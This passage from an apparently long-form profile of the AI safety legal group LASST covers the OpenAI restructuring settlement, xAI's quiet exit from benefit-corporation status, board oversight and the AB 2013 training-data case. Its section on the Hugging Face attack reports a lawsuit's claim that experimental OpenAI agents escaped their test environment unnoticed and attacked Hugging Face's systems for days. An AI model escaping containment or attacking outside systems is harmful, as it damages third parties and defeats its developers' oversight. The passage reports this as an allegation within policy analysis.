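The dates are also evidence against a large role for the coalition. Jennings began her review on October 9, 2024, more than two months before OpenAI published its plan and six months before the April letter. She hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser. Her office says that she and Bonta prompted OpenAI's change of course in May, and its announcement does not mention outside campaigners. OpenAI attributed the change to its board's deliberations, consultation with civic leaders, and talks with both attorneys general. Jennings's office, OpenAI and LASST each have an interest in their own version of events.

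Not For Private Gain was also one of several campaigns. The *List of petitions against OpenAI's for-profit move* starts with Public Citizen, a consumer group, in September. Meta followed in December, and a group of California nonprofits did so in January and April. Former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Musk's suit. The coalition thanked several of these campaigners in its November statement.

The terms are better evidence than the dates. Jennings's office says she had three priorities from the start: the primacy of the safety mission, nonprofit control, and fair treatment of the nonprofit. The coalition won most where its requests matched these priorities, and it lost on the ownership of AGI, which was not among them. This suggests that the attorneys general were following their own agenda.

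The Charter may be an exception. The April letter had asked OpenAI to keep its promise to stop competing and assist, and the settlement requires the PBC to publish the Charter as the principles it will follow. A lawyer in Jennings's office called this one of the "key concessions." The requirement is a more convincing sign of influence than a single word, although her staff could have got the idea from OpenAI's website.

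Whitmer said it was difficult to know what would have happened without the campaign. The attorneys general negotiated with OpenAI in private and could demand documents that the coalition never saw. Without a record of those talks, outsiders cannot tell whether the attorneys general would have settled for less if nobody had written to them.

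## xAI, oversight of OpenAI and Whitmer's present role, 2025 to 2026

While the attorneys general were still negotiating with OpenAI, LASST drew attention to a rival, Elon Musk's xAI, which had already given up its legal duty to the public. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, had been a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC, but it ended that status after about a year and told almost nobody.

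### xAI's benefit status

xAI began as an ordinary Nevada corporation on March 9, 2023, the formation date in the Nevada Secretary of State's *Filing History* (2023). In April it amended its charter to become a benefit corporation. Its new purpose, "to create a material positive impact on society and the environment," mentioned neither AI nor safety. In May 2024 it amended the charter again and dropped the status. This chronology comes from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, which credits LASST for it.

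xAI kept using the label in court. It called itself a "Nevada benefit corporation" when it sued OpenAI in November 2024, and did so again as late as May 2025. Outsiders believed it too. In December 2024, JD Supra's *From Algorithms to Altruism* presented xAI as typical of AI startups that weigh social impact alongside profit. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) still listed it as a benefit corporation.

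CNBC first reported on August 25, 2025, that xAI had ended its status as a public benefit corporation, and LASST published its own account the same day. CNBC relied on records filed with Nevada's secretary of state, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. It is unclear why xAI ended the status, or whether its lawyers knew it had ended when they called the company a public benefit corporation.

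Whitmer had argued in May that a PBC's duty to the public is weak because hardly anyone can enforce it. The xAI episode points to a second weakness, that a company can drop the duty altogether. The Future of Life Institute noted in its July 2025 edition that Nevada's attorney general, unlike Delaware's, could sue a benefit corporation that strayed from its mission, but xAI had given up that status 14 months earlier. Nevada also requires companies to publish annual reports on their public benefit, but only while they remain benefit corporations.

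The OpenAI settlement guards against a quiet exit of this kind by requiring the nonprofit to notify Bonta before it consents to a change in the PBC's mission. This gives him time to object but no veto.

xAI later came under a different kind of scrutiny. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired it on February 2, 2026, and sold shares to the public that June. SpaceX's prospectus warned that investigations into sexually abusive imagery made with xAI's products could cost it access to some markets, as described in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access*. SpaceX listed on June 12 and raised $75 billion. Four days later SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company had left out the departure of xAI's co-founders, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws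 Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Rules on what investors must be told have stronger enforcement behind them than a benefit corporation's duty. But they protect the public only indirectly, when a danger to other people is also a financial risk to shareholders.

### Is the OpenAI settlement working?

A few days after the October 2025 settlement, Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that the powers on paper would mean nothing if nobody used them, and he listed signs that would show whether the settlement was working. He said the best sign would be the nonprofit's board refusing, on safety grounds, something the PBC wanted. He acknowledged that the public might never hear of such a refusal, but the other signs he listed were easier to check.

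The California agreement gave the nonprofit a year to have a second director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. Whitmer pointed out that an existing director could meet this requirement by leaving the PBC's board. He hoped for a newcomer with deep expertise in AI safety, and said that a "shill" for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would be a bad sign. On September 9, 2026, less than seven weeks before the deadline, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who had once worked at OpenAI.

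That is close to what Whitmer asked for. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review published a year after the settlement, called the appointment the bare minimum and suggested it was a public relations move, because it came soon after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the agreement did not require a safety expert, so choosing Christiano went beyond the minimum. The review's criticism of the rest of the board is stronger. Nine of the board's 11 members also sit on the PBC's board, including two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026.

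The agreement lets the nonprofit use the PBC's employees and information for oversight, but Whitmer also wanted the SSC to have its own managers and staff, who would report to the committee and have no other job than supporting it. He thought it was "too much to ask of anybody" to oversee a company of OpenAI's size as a part-time volunteer.

It is unclear whether the SSC has hired anyone. The critics doubt that it has enough staff, but they cite Not For Private Gain's statement from November 2025, which was too early to show what OpenAI would do. They also say that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but by their own account the closures took place over about two years, so some came before the restructuring. They say OpenAI dissolved one of the four, the Preparedness team, right before the Hugging Face attack. Losing such teams matters more if the SSC has to borrow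 its experts from the PBC.

The last group of signs concerned transparency. Whitmer asked OpenAI to publish three things:

- the terms of the nonprofit's warrant
- the board resolution that sets out the SSC's powers
- an explanation of how the promise to stop competing and assist a rival would work in practice

None of these appears to be public as of December 2026. A stock market listing might require OpenAI to disclose the first. OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June 2026, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). US companies can keep a draft prospectus private at first but must publish one before they sell shares. Investors would want to know about a warrant that could dilute their holdings, but they would have less reason to ask how OpenAI would help a competitor.

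Delaware also requires the PBC to report publicly each year on its progress toward the mission. State law normally requires such a report only every two years, and only to shareholders. Whitmer promised that LASST would go through each of the PBC's reports "with a fine-toothed comb" and take any failings to the attorneys general.

### The Hugging Face attack

The attack tested the new structure in a way that was not on Whitmer's list. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental models that OpenAI was still testing attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped the test environment, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. No court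 has ruled on these claims.

The SSC's power to halt a release was of no use here, because OpenAI had not released these models. The committee can also require other safety measures, so it could in principle have demanded tighter controls on testing. But it would first have needed to find out how OpenAI ran its tests, and Whitmer thought four part-time directors could not do that sort of work alone.

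When Bonta accepted the restructuring, he said his office had won concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). About a year later, he sued both the nonprofit and the PBC under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which he could use against any company. The case therefore doesn't test the new option that Whitmer had said the settlement gave the attorneys general, which was to sue OpenAI for breaking its terms. Nor does it test his view that shareholders with at least 2% of the PBC now had a better chance of winning a suit if the company put profit ahead of safety.

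### What *Musk v. Altman* revealed

In May 2025 Whitmer predicted that a trial in Musk's suit against OpenAI would probably make public the operating agreement, the contract that set the rules of OpenAI's old LLC. Musk lost the case in 2026, according to the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*. His defeat left the attorneys general's settlement as the main outside limit on OpenAI's new structure.

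It is unclear whether the operating agreement was disclosed. Discovery produced other information about OpenAI's governance, much of it about its leaders' investments. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman held stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. The largest, worth roughly $1.7 billion, was in Helion, a fusion company that was discussing selling power to OpenAI.

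Cerebras, which makes AI chips, is the case most relevant to Whitmer's concerns. About two months after the settlement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the company. Altman owned shares in Cerebras, and so did Adam D'Angelo, one of the four members of the SSC when the settlement took effect. A company that sells computing power to OpenAI profits when OpenAI builds and runs more models, while the SSC's job is sometimes to slow OpenAI down. A stake in such a company is therefore a more personal pressure than the one Whitmer had worried about. It does not prove that the contract was unfair, and boards can manage such conflicts by having the director step aside.

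The critics report that the disclosures led the House Oversight Committee to open an investigation and ten state attorneys general to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's business dealings before any share sale.

### The training data case

In its most substantial court filing of 2026, LASST took the same side as Bonta, whom it had spent much of the previous year lobbying. The case concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires companies offering generative AI to the public to post a summary of the data they used to train it. xAI sued to overturn the law, arguing that it violates the company's right to free speech. A federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

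On July 22, 2026, LASST filed a brief supporting the law with 28 scholars and civil society groups. The 28 included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and Encode, LASST's ally in the OpenAI campaign. All parties consented to the filing, so LASST avoided the obstacle that had kept its *McKinniss* brief out of court.

The dispute is mostly about how strictly the judges should review the law. US courts are usually hostile to laws that force people to speak, but they are more lenient about commercial speech, such as labels and advertisements. They are most lenient when a company has to disclose uncontroversial facts. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, such a requirement generally survives if it serves a legitimate purpose and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

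In LASST's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), the coalition compared the summary to an ingredient label. It describes what went into a product without requiring the company to hand over its data or source code. The coalition argued that parents might want to know whether a chatbot learned from abusive material, and businesses whether a product exposes them to copyright claims. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) includes in its summary of the argument the point that xAI had already complied with the law without apparent harm.

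The precedents are mixed. In 2024 the same appeals court sided with X Corp., Musk's social media company, in its challenge to a California law that made platforms report how they moderate categories of posts such as hate speech. The judges thought those reports were probably not commercial speech. LASST can answer that deciding what counts as hate speech involves a contested opinion, whereas the source of a dataset is a fact. LASST relied heavily on a 2025 decision, *Stolfi*, in which the court viewed commercial speech more broadly, but an application to suspend that decision was pending when it filed.

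Training data is only distantly related to the catastrophes LASST was founded to prevent, but the ruling could set a precedent. In its press release, LASST said the ruling would affect other AI transparency laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. As in *McKinniss*, LASST cared about the court's reasoning as well as the result. If the judges treated a summary of training data as protected opinion, AI companies could make the same argument against safety reports, which involve more judgment.

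Whitmer said in the release that the First Amendment should not shield AI companies from "basic product disclosure requirements that apply to every other industry." That overstates how settled the law is, as X Corp.'s victory shows.

### LASST's staff and Whitmer's role

The July release lists Whitmer as LASST's founder, the title Whitmer also uses on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ben Rashkovich, LASST's senior counsel, signed the AB 2013 brief with an outside lawyer, Jason Harrow of Gerstein Harrow. Rashkovich previously worked in the Federal Trade Commission's Technology Enforcement Division, according to Tech Policy Press' *Ben Rashkovich*. LASST relied on Quinn Emanuel to represent it in the pathogen cases, so having its own lawyer on a major brief suggests it can now do more of this work itself. Amber Scorah handles LASST's press inquiries. It is unclear whether Vivian Dong, who co-wrote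 the May 2025 letter on OpenAI, still works there.

LASST has an office address on Park Avenue in New York and advertised for another lawyer in 2026. Its budget and main donors are not clear from its public statements. In the brief, it says only that nobody other than the coalition, its members and their lawyers paid for the filing.

LASST also supports people who report wrongdoing at AI companies. AIWI, which directs AI whistleblowers to sources of help, lists LASST among them. LASST helps only people who act legally and in good faith, which excludes anyone who obtained information by illegal means such as hacking. Whistleblowers could give LASST private company information that its public records requests rarely reveal.
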